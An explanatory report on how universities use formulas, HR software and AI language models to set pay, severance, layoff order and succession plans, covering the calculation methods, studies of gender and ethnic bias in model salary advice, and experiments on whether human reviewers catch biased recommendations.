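# Accountability for software-assisted pay, severance and succession decisions in universities

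## What does it mean for software to set pay, severance or a succession plan?

Universities decide what their professors, administrators, technicians, librarians and maintenance crews earn, whose jobs end when money runs short, and who takes over when a dean or president leaves. Software plays a part in many of these decisions. Some of it is as simple as a payroll program that multiplies a week's pay by years of service. Newer products include general AI models such as ChatGPT, which can summarize a personnel file or draft a letter to the employee.

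An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking, figure or text replaces or substantially shapes a human decision about a person. The definition depends on how the output affects the decision, not on the technique used to produce it. It includes a spreadsheet that sets someone's raise, even though spreadsheets aren't usually considered AI, but not a chatbot that corrects the spelling in the letter announcing the raise.

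Compensation means salary plus anything else of value that an employer gives for work: bonuses, insurance, retirement contributions and, for some presidents, a house or deferred pay. Severance is money or benefits that an employer pays when employment ends. A formula, contract or negotiation determines the amount. A reduction in force eliminates several positions at once for financial or organizational reasons, though universities can define the term more broadly. The University of Utah's *Reduction in Force and Severance Pay* (2026) also counts a cut in hours and lists reasons ranging from lack of funds to the expiry of a research grant. A succession plan records who could fill a leadership post, how ready each person is and what preparation they still need.

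### Who decides in a university

The governing board, whose members are usually called trustees or regents, appoints the president, sets the president's pay and agrees to the terms of departure. The president and vice presidents set the pay of the officers below them, sometimes with the board's approval. Human resources administers the pay grades and layoff procedures for most other staff. For faculty, a dean typically proposes raises from a pool allotted by the provost, the chief academic officer. A committee of fellow professors may first rate each person's research and teaching. Where the faculty has a union, its contract may fix minimum salaries or general increases.

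Discretion tends to grow with rank, as severance rules show. Under the University of New Haven's *Severance Policy Procedure* (2023), administrative employees at this private institution get one week's pay for each completed year of full-time service, up to 24 weeks. Officers get whatever "the circumstances involved" call for, subject to the president's approval and never less than that formula gives. The clause on officers does not cover the president. Pacific University, also private, leaves severance for staff and administrators to the university's discretion and requires approval from its legal office and its vice president for finance. A program could calculate an ordinary New Haven administrator's severance from little more than a hire date and a salary, but it could contribute only evidence or advice on a vice president's, because no formula sets the amount above the minimum.

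Public and private universities differ mainly in the rules that bind their decision-makers. Public universities are part of state government or closely tied to it, so statutes, civil-service rules and legislative budgets can limit what administrators may offer, and open-records laws usually make salaries public. Private universities must follow their own charters, bylaws and contracts, along with the general employment and tax law that applies to other private employers. Unions bargain in both sectors. Harvard University's *Article XX. Severance* (2026) is a management proposal from such a negotiation, dated June 4, and would bind the university only if both sides agreed to it.

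The power to decide is often split even for a single layoff. At Utah, a public university, the department picks the positions to eliminate and human resources must approve the request. The policy then sets the order of layoffs within the chosen job titles. Temporary staff leave first, then probationary staff, then people with a recent disciplinary action or a written evaluation substantially below their colleagues'. Seniority determines the order for everyone else. The policy mentions no software. A program could easily sort staff by seniority, but only after people had judged which jobs the department can do without and whose evaluations count as substantially lower.

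### Four degrees of involvement

Software can calculate a result from a fixed rule, supply evidence, recommend an outcome, or make a decision that stands unless someone objects. These roles differ in how much work remains for a person after the software produces its output.

Calculation leaves the least room for argument about the machine and the most for argument about the rule. UC Santa Cruz's *Layoff Options Breakdown for PPSM (Personnel Policies for Staff Members) Employees* grants one week of salary for each full year of service, up to 16 weeks. Berkeley Lab's *Severance* (2022), from a national laboratory that the University of California manages, has a slightly richer formula:

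weeks of severance = the smaller of 26 and R(years of service × fraction of full time)

Berkeley Lab's severance policy rounds full-time-equivalent service to whole years, counting a remainder of six months or more as a full year. An employee with 5.25 years at full time gets five weeks' pay, one with 5.5 years gets six, and one with ten years at half time gets five. At Santa Cruz, an employee with 5.5 years would get five weeks because only full years count. Neither policy names a software program, and Berkeley Lab makes its payroll office responsible for the calculation. The Virginia Department of Human Resource Management offers state employees a software calculator that rounds service up to the next year. Under its instructions, the human resources office of the employee's agency determines the actual amount.

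Even a fixed rule can need interpreting before it is coded. Harvard's proposal offers one week of pay per year to employees with "up to seven" years of service and one and a half weeks per year to those with "at least seven". Someone with exactly seven years fits both brackets and could claim either 7 or 10.5 weeks of pay. Whoever programs the rule has to pick one, and the program will apply it to every such employee, probably without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

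Supplying evidence means giving a decision-maker facts, summaries or comparisons without proposing an outcome. Washington State University's *AI Guidance for HCM & Finance Activities* (HCM is human capital management, the industry term for personnel software) allows staff to use sensitive data in queries to the AI tools inside Workday, the university's personnel and finance system. An administrator could in principle ask such a tool what people in a given job earn, but would still have to decide what to pay. The guidance does not describe this use or discuss setting salaries, severance or succession. Even when software only supplies evidence, the person or program that selects the comparisons can influence the decision.

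A recommendation is an output that a person with authority must accept, change or reject before it takes effect. A fairly harmless example is Nayya, an AI product that asks University of Kentucky employees about their family, health and finances, then suggests which of the university's benefit plans might suit them. Frederick described it to the university's trustees in *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Technology to Support Our Employees*. Between April 28 and May 16 of the enrollment season she described, 3,769 employees opened it, or 14.1% of those eligible for benefits, and 3,282 finished the questionnaire. The university gets Nayya free through its contract with Prudential, its life insurance vendor, and does not see employees' answers.

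Benefits are part of compensation, but Nayya does not set anyone's pay. The employee who accepts its advice also bears the result, whereas when a system recommends a raise or a layoff, a manager accepts the advice and somebody else bears the consequences. This difference matters for accountability. Universities have begun to promise that a person will make the decision, at least in hiring. Painter, the chief human resources officer of the University of Illinois System, instructed its universities to state in job postings from January 2026 that AI tools may help review candidates but that "all employment decisions will be made by a person." The statement does not specify how much of a candidate's file that person will read.

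Software decides by default when its output takes effect unless someone objects. The closest university parallel is again benefits enrollment, which uses a default rule but no AI. In the year Frederick described, Kentucky required an active choice only from employees whose health plan the university had eliminated. In this kind of passive enrollment, existing choices generally carry over for anyone who does nothing. A pay system would work the same way if it loaded proposed raises into payroll on a fixed date unless a dean stopped them. No university is publicly known to do that with an AI model's proposals.

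An institution's description of its system may not match how much the system decides in practice. If a dean approves every recommended raise without reviewing it, the software is in effect setting pay, regardless of how the institution describes it.

### Accountability, automation bias and opacity

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In a university, the actor might be a dean who withheld a raise, and the forum might be a grievance panel, the provost or a court. For a president's severance, the actor is the board, and the forum may be a state legislature, a regulator or, more loosely, the faculty and the press.

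The definition shows how a program's involvement can damage accountability. A dean who can only report that "the system" produced a figure has not justified it. The program cannot answer for the figure in the dean's place, because a grievance panel cannot discipline it. Someone must be able to give the forum reasons that it can test.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Experiments have measured how often reviewers do this. The bias weakens the actor's side of the accountability relationship, because the person who signs the decision has not really made it. Opacity means that an affected person or a decision-maker cannot learn how an output was produced. A vendor may keep its method secret, or a model may be too complex for its users to trace. In some offices, people may not even know that AI was involved.

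Many institutions respond to both worries by promising human review. That review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome. A human resources officer who receives a ranked list of 200 names an hour before a deadline has the authority but lacks most of the other three.

### What universities report doing

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a university letting an AI model alone set a salary, a severance payment or a succession plan, but surveys show heavy use of AI for the administrative work around such decisions.

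The trade publication *Inside Higher Ed* polled 376 provosts, mostly at public and private nonprofit institutions, in July and August 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. *From AI Use to Funding Cuts* (Whitford, 2026) reports that about seven in ten use AI in their own work at least weekly, 71% use it to summarize documents and reports, and 65% use it to draft communications to faculty, staff or students. *Dartmouth Provost's 'AI Dependency' Sparks Backlash* (Palmer, 2026) gives the same drafting figure from the survey but reports 71% as the share who use AI for any purpose. Both 71% figures can be right only if nearly every provost who uses AI uses it for summaries.

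Summaries deserve more attention here than drafts because a provost who reads a model's summary of a promotion file instead of the file itself lets the model's output determine which evidence counts. The published results do not identify which documents provosts summarize, so the frequency of this practice is unknown. Some survey respondents said they use AI to find data from other institutions. Salary comparisons use this kind of data, though the respondents did not mention salaries.

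Using software to draft text can also raise disputes about who did the thinking. Palmer described calls at Dartmouth College to dismiss the provost, Santiago Schnell, after detection software labeled most of the text in his recent professional articles as AI-written. Schnell acknowledged using ChatGPT but denied that it had replaced his judgment or authorship. The case concerned articles rather than personnel decisions, but an administrator could offer the same defense for a personnel letter.

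A broader survey of staff and faculty, *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* by the university technology association EDUCAUSE, drew 1,960 responses in autumn 2025, most of them from the United States. Of the respondents, 94% had used AI tools for work in the previous six months, and 56% had used tools that their institution did not provide. Only 54% knew of any policy or guideline on such use. Among executive leaders, 38% knew of none. Of those who answered a question about who has authority over these policies, 59% named institution-wide leadership and 53% named the technology department, while 9% named human resources.

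The most common uses of AI in EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education Survey* were brainstorming, drafting emails and summarizing. Just 6% of respondents had used it to screen applications, but the sample included many people who never screen applicants. The questionnaire listed 29 named tasks and an "other" box, with no option for setting pay, choosing layoffs, calculating severance or planning succession, so the results don't show that AI stays out of those decisions. Respondents may also have been unaware of some of their own AI use. One remarked that AI is built into the school's ordinary software packages, so "you don't really know when you are being prompted" by it.

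The two surveys seem to disagree about how many universities have an AI strategy. Whitford reported that one in ten provosts works at an institution with a centralized AI strategy, while EDUCAUSE reported that 92% of respondents work at institutions with a work-related one. Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. EDUCAUSE let respondents choose elements of a strategy from a long list, and running a pilot or encouraging staff to try the tools was enough to count.

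The best evidence on human resources offices comes from CUPA-HR, the field's professional association, which analyzed responses from the 349 human resources employees who answered the EDUCAUSE survey. *AI Adoption and Attitudes in Higher Ed HR* (Burrell, March 2026) reports that most of them knew of no policy guiding their use of AI. They used it more for writing and brainstorming than for spreadsheets, analytics or automation, the uses closest to setting a pay or severance figure. CUPA-HR's *How AI Is Transforming Your Work* (2025) similarly suggests having AI write job descriptions, build training programs and coach employees on their careers. Career coaching can help prepare people for succession, but it does not rank anyone for a post.

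Employers in general show a similar pattern. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals in all industries, surveyed its panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, which gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. The survey found that 39% of human resources departments used AI, most often for recruiting (27%). Use for work with top executives and boards was 2% or less, and talent management, which usually includes succession planning, was among the areas with the least adoption. The report lists compensation analysis and succession-risk analysis among the tasks that human resources professionals would like AI tools to do.

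## How does the software reach a figure or a ranking, and how far can it be trusted?

A merit matrix looks up a raise in a table, a severance formula multiplies years of service by a set number of weeks' pay, and a departure-risk model compares current employees with people who have already quit. A language model writes a plausible answer to whatever question someone types. Any of these tools can be wrong, but a language model, unlike a fixed formula, can also give different answers to the same question.

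### Market pricing and merit matrices

For staff jobs, the calculation usually starts with market pricing. Human resources matches each job to a similar one in salary surveys, finds out what other employers pay for it and builds a salary range around that amount. Texas Southern University, a public institution, describes the midpoint of each range in its staff pay guidelines as its "desired competitive job rate relative to the external market". The next step compares each employee with that midpoint:

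compa-ratio = salary ÷ midpoint of the salary range

The University of Waterloo, a public university in Canada, tells its staff in *Understanding Staff Salary Increases* that a compa-ratio of 100% means an employee earns the market median, provided that the midpoint of the salary range is the median.

A merit matrix combines the compa-ratio with a performance rating. Marshall University's *Performance-Based Compensation* gives the example of an employee with a rating of 3.2 ("exceeds expectations") and a compa-ratio of 75%, who falls into the 4% raise category. A colleague with the same rating whose pay is nearer the top of the range may get a smaller percentage. Marshall, a public university in West Virginia, treats the matrix as a guideline, and the budget or other approved adjustments can change the final amount.

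Middlebury's *Merit Matrix Raise Allocation Based on a 2.00% Pool* (2016) shows a complete matrix from a private college:

| Performance rating | Lower third of range | Middle third | Top third | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant improvement required | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Approached expectations | 1.00% | 0.67% | 0% | 0% |
| Achieved expectations | 2.33% | 2.00% | 1.67% | 1.33% |
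| Exceeded expectations | 2.67% | 2.33% | 2.00% | 1.67% |

Someone in the lower third with a $60,000 salary would get a raise of $1,398 for achieving expectations, $1,602 for exceeding them and $600 for only approaching them. The software can calculate these amounts perfectly, but they depend on which rating a supervisor chooses. Choosing "exceeding" instead of "achieving" adds $204, while choosing "approaching" removes $798, more than half the raise.

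The result also depends on which survey job the position is matched to. Marshall considers 80% to 120% of the midpoint competitive, so an employee earning $60,000 would look underpaid if the matched job's midpoint were $80,000 (75%) but adequately paid if it were $70,000 (86%). A merit matrix needs no AI, and neither Marshall nor Middlebury describes its matrix as AI.

Universities differ in how much managers can change a calculated raise. At Waterloo, nobody can adjust the basic increase, but the leader of a salary pool can adjust the supplemental part for each employee, as long as the raise doesn't take anyone past their target salary. The University of Colorado Boulder's *University staff standardized pay increase allocation process* is stricter. Since July 2020, staff with the same performance rating get the same merit increase across the campus, and the raises go into PeopleSoft, an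 Oracle personnel system, in one central upload. A Boulder supervisor can still influence a merit raise through the rating.

### Severance formulas

A severance program takes the employee's service and pay from the personnel record and applies the university's formula. Suppose that a university offers two weeks' pay per year of service, and an employee with a $78,000 salary has worked there for 12 years:

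weekly pay = $78,000 ÷ 52 = $1,500

severance = 12 years × 2 weeks × $1,500 = $36,000

If the record shows nine years instead of 12, the program produces $27,000, and the employee loses $9,000, a quarter of the payment due. This could happen if the system restarted the count after a break in service, or if an earlier grant-funded appointment was missing from a new database.

The calculation would give $27,000 every time, so repeating it would not reveal the error. Somebody has to compare the record with a source outside the system, such as the original appointment letter. A maximum can also hide the error. If the policy capped the payment at 16 weeks, the limit at UC Santa Cruz, the correct and incorrect records would both produce $24,000, and the error would remain in the file for the next calculation that uses it.

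A mistake in the rule that counts service harms everyone with the same kind of work history, while a typing error usually harms one person. The rule mistake may also be harder to notice, because the affected payments all look alike.

### Weighted scores for choosing positions to cut

A weighted score reduces several judgments to one number. The university rates each person or position on several criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. For three criteria:

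score = (weight₁ × performance) + (weight₂ × skills) + (weight₃ × seniority)

Consider two employees whose ratings stay the same while the weights change:

| | Performance | Skills | Seniority | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | 80 | 40 | 90 | 70 | 75 |
| Employee B | 70 | 90 | 50 | 72 | 68 |

If the lower scorer is dismissed, A loses the job under the first set of weights and B under the second. With performance kept at half the score, as it is in both sets, the order reverses when the weight on skills passes about 0.28. The right weights depend on what the university will need after the cuts, so they can't be worked out from the ratings.

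Raising A's performance rating from 80 to 84 would also erase B's two-point lead under the first weights, and few supervisors can rate people that precisely.

Someone must also choose how to convert years of service into a score. Suppose the longest-serving person in the pool gets 100 points and everyone else is scored in proportion. If the longest service is 20 years, A's 18 years earn 90 points and B's ten earn 50. If the pool expands to include a colleague with 40 years, A's and B's seniority scores fall to 45 and 25. Under the second set of weights, A's overall lead shrinks from seven points to one, although nothing about either employee has changed.

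The University of Utah's staged layoff order avoids weights, so long service can't make up for a substantially lower evaluation. The drawback is that its sharp boundary can separate two employees with nearly equal evaluations. A university that prefers weighted scores can at least calculate them with several defensible sets of weights and closely review anyone whose rank changes.

### Readiness grids and suggested successors

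A readiness grid lists possible successors for a post and how soon each could take it, often with a rating of their long-term potential. In Workday, people supply these judgments. According to Workday's *Setup Considerations* for succession, updated in August 2026, anyone adding a candidate to a plan must select a readiness value from a list the institution has defined. The plans don't suggest candidates based on skills, though administrators can fill them from a talent pool that selects workers by chosen qualifications. The software can also compare up to five workers side by side.

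Instructions from the Texas A&M University System, a public system, describe the manual process. Staff search for candidates by name or identification number, indicate their readiness, and mark who is the top candidate or could fill the post temporarily. The resulting plan records its author's opinions, though it may look systematic, and omits anyone the author didn't think of.

Oracle's products can do more of the selecting. Oracle's *Redwood* documentation describes a team succession dashboard with a grid that shows each employee's potential, the risk of losing that person and the impact of the loss. Oracle's *How You Add Artificial Intelligence Recommended Candidates to Succession Plans* describes an optional feature that uses machine learning and what Oracle calls "web-scale data" to suggest successors. The feature uses employees' talent profiles and a model profile of the job, and ranks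 the candidates by the strength of the recommendation. The instructions do not explain how the software calculates that strength.

The feature depends on profiles, so an employee with an incomplete profile might rank low for reasons unrelated to ability. If a manager changes the job attached to a plan, candidates already added from the AI list stay in the plan until someone removes them, even though they were suggested for the previous job.

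Oracle also offers the *Succession Planning Advisor Agent*, a language model that can use other software to carry out tasks. Its sample questions include "Who can replace Jorge Blum?" and "Which employees are likely to leave the organization?" It answers from records that the manager has permission to see. According to the update notes for Oracle's *Redwood* pages, the agent can also create a plan, add candidates and change their ranking or readiness. A misunderstood request could therefore change a person's official record as well as produce a bad answer. The documentation describes what the products can do but doesn't show how many universities have turned the features on.

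### Predicting who will leave

Some departure-risk scores are calculated from rules that an administrator sets. Oracle's *Managing Retention Strategy*, which documents the older PeopleSoft software, gives the example of adding five points to the risk score of every employee who has a highly desirable skill. The software does not use data on past departures to set the points.

Workday's survey product, Peakon, uses a statistical model instead. Workday's *Concept* page on attrition prediction (2024) describes a model trained on "millions of survey data points" and the departures that followed. It uses five factors:

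- whether employees would recommend the organization as a place to work
- whether they would stay if another organization offered them the same job
- whether they feel that they are growing professionally
- how often they respond to surveys
- how long they have worked there

The model calculates a risk for each employee, averages these risks within each group, such as a department, and compares the group's average with the organization's. It labels groups in the top 10% "severe" and those in the bottom 10% "minimal".

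These labels are relative, so a group can be labeled severe even in a year when hardly anyone leaves, and a group labeled minimal may still lose many people if the whole university is in trouble. Workday leaves it to each customer to make sure the feature's use doesn't cause discrimination.

A separate Workday tool, Retention Risk, looks for individual "key talent" whose attributes resemble those of workers who left, according to Workday's *Concept* page on the application (2023). Workday's setup *Steps* require at least 18 months of data on voluntary departures, pay and performance, and at least 250 current employees in each selected organization. The analysis covers only full-time staff, so a university could not use it to identify part-time instructors who might leave. Because the tool relies on data about past leavers, a new president or a sudden budget cut could also make its results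 less useful.

Even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 50 of a university's 1,000 employees will leave next year. A model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else:

- 80% of 50 leavers = 40 correct flags
- 10% of 950 stayers = 95 false flags
- total flagged = 135, of whom 40, or about 30%, will leave

About seven in ten flagged employees would have stayed, and the model misses ten people who leave. If 200 employees were going to leave, the same error rates would produce 160 correct flags and 80 false ones, so only a third of flagged employees would have stayed. A vendor's claim that its model catches 80% of leavers is therefore hard to interpret without the false-flag rate and the number of people who usually leave.

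A flag like this might justify a conversation about workload, but it is weak grounds for removing someone from a succession plan. The prediction also becomes difficult to check once managers act on it. If a flagged employee gets a raise and stays, nobody knows whether the raise persuaded them to stay or the prediction was wrong.

### How past pay carries an old gap forward

Software that learns what to pay from past salaries can reproduce unfair differences in them. Suppose a university has 100 men and 100 women in the same job with the same performance, and pays the men $80,000 and the women $76,000. A program learns to predict salaries by averaging the pay of employees who are similar in its data, then proposes pay for new employees with the same mix of backgrounds.

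If nothing in the data distinguishes the men from the women, the program proposes $78,000 for everybody and the gap disappears. But if it uses previous salaries that contain the same gap, it can propose $80,000 for the men and $76,000 for the women.

Removing both gender and previous salary does not always solve the problem. Suppose that the data include career breaks, which 50 of the women and ten of the men have taken:

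- with a break: (50 × $76,000 + 10 × $80,000) ÷ 60 = $76,667
- without a break: (50 × $76,000 + 90 × $80,000) ÷ 140 = $78,571

The program would then offer women $77,619 on average and men $78,381. This $762 difference brings back about a fifth of the old gap, even though the program isn't given anyone's gender and the breaks had no effect on performance. Other characteristics that differ between men and women could bring back more of the gap.

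Testing the program against past salaries would make matters worse. The unfair salaries would count as correct answers, so the version that reproduces the full pay gap would have the smallest errors. An audit needs to compare the proposed pay of people who do similar work at a similar standard.

Raises can also perpetuate the gap. With equal 3% raises every year, a $4,000 difference grows to $5,376 after ten years. A merit matrix may counter this by giving larger percentage raises to people lower in the pay range. Under Middlebury's percentages for employees who achieve expectations, a woman earning $76,000 in the lower third would get $1,771 and a man earning $80,000 in the middle third would get $1,600. The gap would shrink by only $171 in the first year.

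### Asking a language model for a figure

A language model splits a question into small pieces of text and calculates how likely each possible next piece is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. When someone asks for a salary, the model produces a number that fits the question and the patterns in its training data. It can look up current pay only if a product connects it to a salary survey, a personnel system or the web.

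A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the selection. A higher temperature produces more varied answers. A temperature of zero makes answers more stable, but Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) note in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* that it does not guarantee identical ones.

One experiment is useful for market pricing because it compared models' salary estimates with actual wage records. Eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, estimated pay for 2,004 jobs in files from the US Department of Labor. They received each job's title, occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions. On average, they overestimated pay by 3.5% for ordinary jobs and 11% for closely matched jobs related to AI.

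Trabelsi and colleagues then swapped the titles in 495 pairs of jobs and changed nothing else. An AI-related title raised the estimate by about 10%, whereas the recorded wages for the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher. A department that asked a model for the market rate might therefore get a higher figure just by putting AI in the job title. The researchers gave the models no access to salary data, so connecting a model to a good salary survey might reduce the error.

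### Gender and ethnicity in pay advice

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a job applicant's identity changes the salary that a model advises them to request. The applicant sought a junior or senior specialist position in Denver in one of five fields: business administration, engineering, law, medicine or social sciences. A sentence in the prompt gave the applicant's sex, ethnicity or migration status. Four models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered each version of the prompt 30 times.

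The researchers compared the answers in pairs, such as women with men or refugees with expatriates. Of 400 pairs, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. Some of the recommended salaries were substantially lower for women than for men, and refugees mostly got lower figures too. In 35 of 40 tests comparing a "male Asian expatriate" with a "female Hispanic refugee", the recommended salary was significantly higher for the man. This is an extreme case, because the researchers built these two applicants from the groups with the highest and lowest average recommended salaries.

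A general fairness check may miss the problem, as their other tests show. When models took a multiple-choice knowledge test while playing people of different backgrounds, only five of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, and only two did after a statistical correction.

Newer models still give different advice to men and women. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 80,000 queries to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The candidates had identical qualifications, and only their first names and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, with average differences ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

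The models in that experiment also ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate. They ranked severance packages, equity and relocation assistance higher for men, and remote work and parental leave higher for women. The odds of severance ranking as more important were about 27% lower for women. Born and colleagues did not test whether candidates follow such advice. If they do, a woman might ask a university for less money and a weaker exit package before the university runs its own pay software.

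Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested the employer's side with older models. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the implied gender and ethnicity but not the work history, education or skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the men's versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

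Names and pronouns were only part of the cause. The men's versions also used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the women's used "empathetic" and "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues separated these descriptions from the names. The words associated with men raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and role, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four.

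Hiding names in a personnel file might therefore leave much of the difference in place. Recommendation letters and performance reviews contain many such descriptions. Keita and colleagues cite earlier research that found that letters described women in warmer, more communal terms than men.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The applicants' names signaled race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

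That result is reassuring about large demographic differences in hiring decisions, but it doesn't settle the question of pay. A five-point rating or a shortlisting decision is much coarser than a salary, and a difference of 1% or 2% matters when it affects someone's pay every year. The models could also usually identify the obvious tests. When asked what a side-by-side comparison of identical applicants was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They rarely described rankings that way when a mix of stronger and weaker applications disguised the purpose, and those rankings showed no significant demographic difference either.

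The experiments give better evidence of gender gaps in salary advice than of demographic bias in hiring ratings. Passing a fairness test for hiring therefore does not show that a vendor's product sets pay fairly.

### Wording and repeated runs

The way someone asks a chatbot for a salary figure can affect the answer as much as who the employee is. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, asked four versions of ChatGPT for an opening salary offer for a recent graduate joining Google. They varied the graduate's pronouns, university and major, and wrote each question from both the employee's and the employer's point of view. They submitted each of the 7,600 prompts to every version 13 times.

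Gender made a statistically significant difference in all four versions of ChatGPT, but the largest gaps came from changing the version or whether the candidate or the employer was asking. A candidate and a dean could ask the same service about the same job and begin negotiations with different "market" figures. They might also have been using different versions, because ChatGPT at the time moved users to another version when they reached their usage limits.

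Newer models also vary in their sensitivity to wording. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) tested five models with three versions of a prompt about acceptable payment for a person's time. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were the most stable. GPT-5.4-Mini's answers barely differed between continents under one version but clearly differed under the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 accepted only payments above $25 under the third version. The models had to judge what work is worth, which is similar to setting a salary but not the same task.

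The role a model is told to play can also change its salary estimate. When Keita and colleagues told models to answer as a senior human resources expert instead of an ordinary recruiter, the average estimate rose by 7.2% for Llama and fell by 9.4% for Mistral. For four of the five models, this change was larger than the gap between men and women. Some of the change may reflect differences in how the researchers ran the models, particularly Mistral.

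Vohra and Ravikiran found no detectable change in racial differences when they paraphrased their hiring instructions. However, candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a ranking position, an effect comparable to the largest demographic difference in the same rankings. A university that asks a model to rank possible deans could shuffle the names and repeat the request several times to see whether the ranking stays the same.

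The software's results can also vary randomly when the same request is repeated. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded the same 435 students' exams four times. The scores agreed very closely overall, with a reliability coefficient of 0.99 out of a possible 1, but only 49% of the students got the same total every time. Such small differences would matter in a personnel system if a single point separated two raises or determined who lost a job.

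Averaging several runs can reduce random variation, but it does not correct an error that appears in all of them. If a model consistently advises women to ask for less, the average of 100 answers will estimate that lower figure more precisely.

### Are unaided managers any better?

Managers can also be inconsistent. Two deans may give different raises to people with similar records, and the same dean may judge a file differently on another day. Boulder's standardized process prevents some of this by giving everyone with the same rating the same merit increase. Fixed formulas have a clear advantage here if the ratings and records are sound.

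The exam-grading experiment suggests that structured questions can also make language models more consistent. The researchers divided the grading into 28 yes-or-no criteria instead of asking the model for an overall impression, and they credit this method for the high agreement between runs. A university could ask a model whether a file documents particular duties or achievements, have a person check the answers, and use a published formula to calculate the raise. The results would probably be more stable than if the model were asked what the employee deserves, though the experiment did not test personnel files.

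Human decisions are not free of bias either. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. The corresponding gap in shortlisting by Vohra and Ravikiran's models was 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The applications and decisions differed, so this comparison does not prove that models are fairer, but it weakens the assumption that removing the software would remove the bias.

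None of these studies gave the same salary, layoff or succession cases to both university managers and software. The argument that software is more consistent is therefore strong for a fixed rule, promising for a model that answers narrow questions, and weak for a chatbot asked to name a salary. Software does help an investigator in one practical way, because the university can change a single detail in a file, rerun the calculation and see whether the result changes, which it can't do with a manager's past decision.

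## Do human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

A wrong salary estimate does no harm if the reviewer notices and corrects it. Universities rely on this when they promise that a person will make every decision, as the University of Illinois System does for hiring. In a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), four in five employers with AI hiring tools reported that a person checks each application before they turn anyone down. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist who has tested such reviews, calls the promise of human review "the standard reassurance" in Monash University's *AI blind spot*.

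In experiments, reviewers correct some errors and leave many others partly or wholly in place. They do worst when checking takes effort or when the error can't be seen in a single case. Nearly all of this evidence comes from hiring, schools, courts and medicine, and none involves deans or trustees.

### How researchers measure a missed mistake

Researchers can count missed mistakes only if they know the right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, describes a method that separates automation bias from other errors. People judge a case alone, see the software's advice and then judge again. The researchers count how often wrong advice overturns a judgment that was correct at first. Suppose 100 reviewers rightly conclude that an employee has earned a raise, and the software then recommends against it. If 15 of them change their minds, the software has caused 15 errors.

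Other experiments compare groups. Some compare people who receive advice with people who receive none, which shows how much the advice changes decisions. Others give everyone the same advice but tell one group it came from a machine and the other that it came from a human expert, which shows whether people defer to machines in particular. Reviewers who follow all advice, whoever gives it, would show a large effect in the first kind of experiment and none in the second.

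### Biased advice about job candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effects. The researchers asked 528 adults in the United States, who were not human resources professionals, to screen résumés online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified, partly to disguise the purpose of the experiment. Choosing three people usually meant choosing more from one racial group than the other.

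Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations that the researchers had designed to be balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. The results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, followed the advice closely:

| Recommendations | Share favoring white candidates | Participants' chance of choosing more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
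| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Completely biased toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People resisted the AI's bias slightly when it was total and hardly at all when it was moderate. The researchers had based the moderate level on real language models. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington.

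Doubting the software did little to protect participants from its influence. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favor white candidates for well-paid jobs when the advice completely favored candidates of other races. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, though Wilson and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory.

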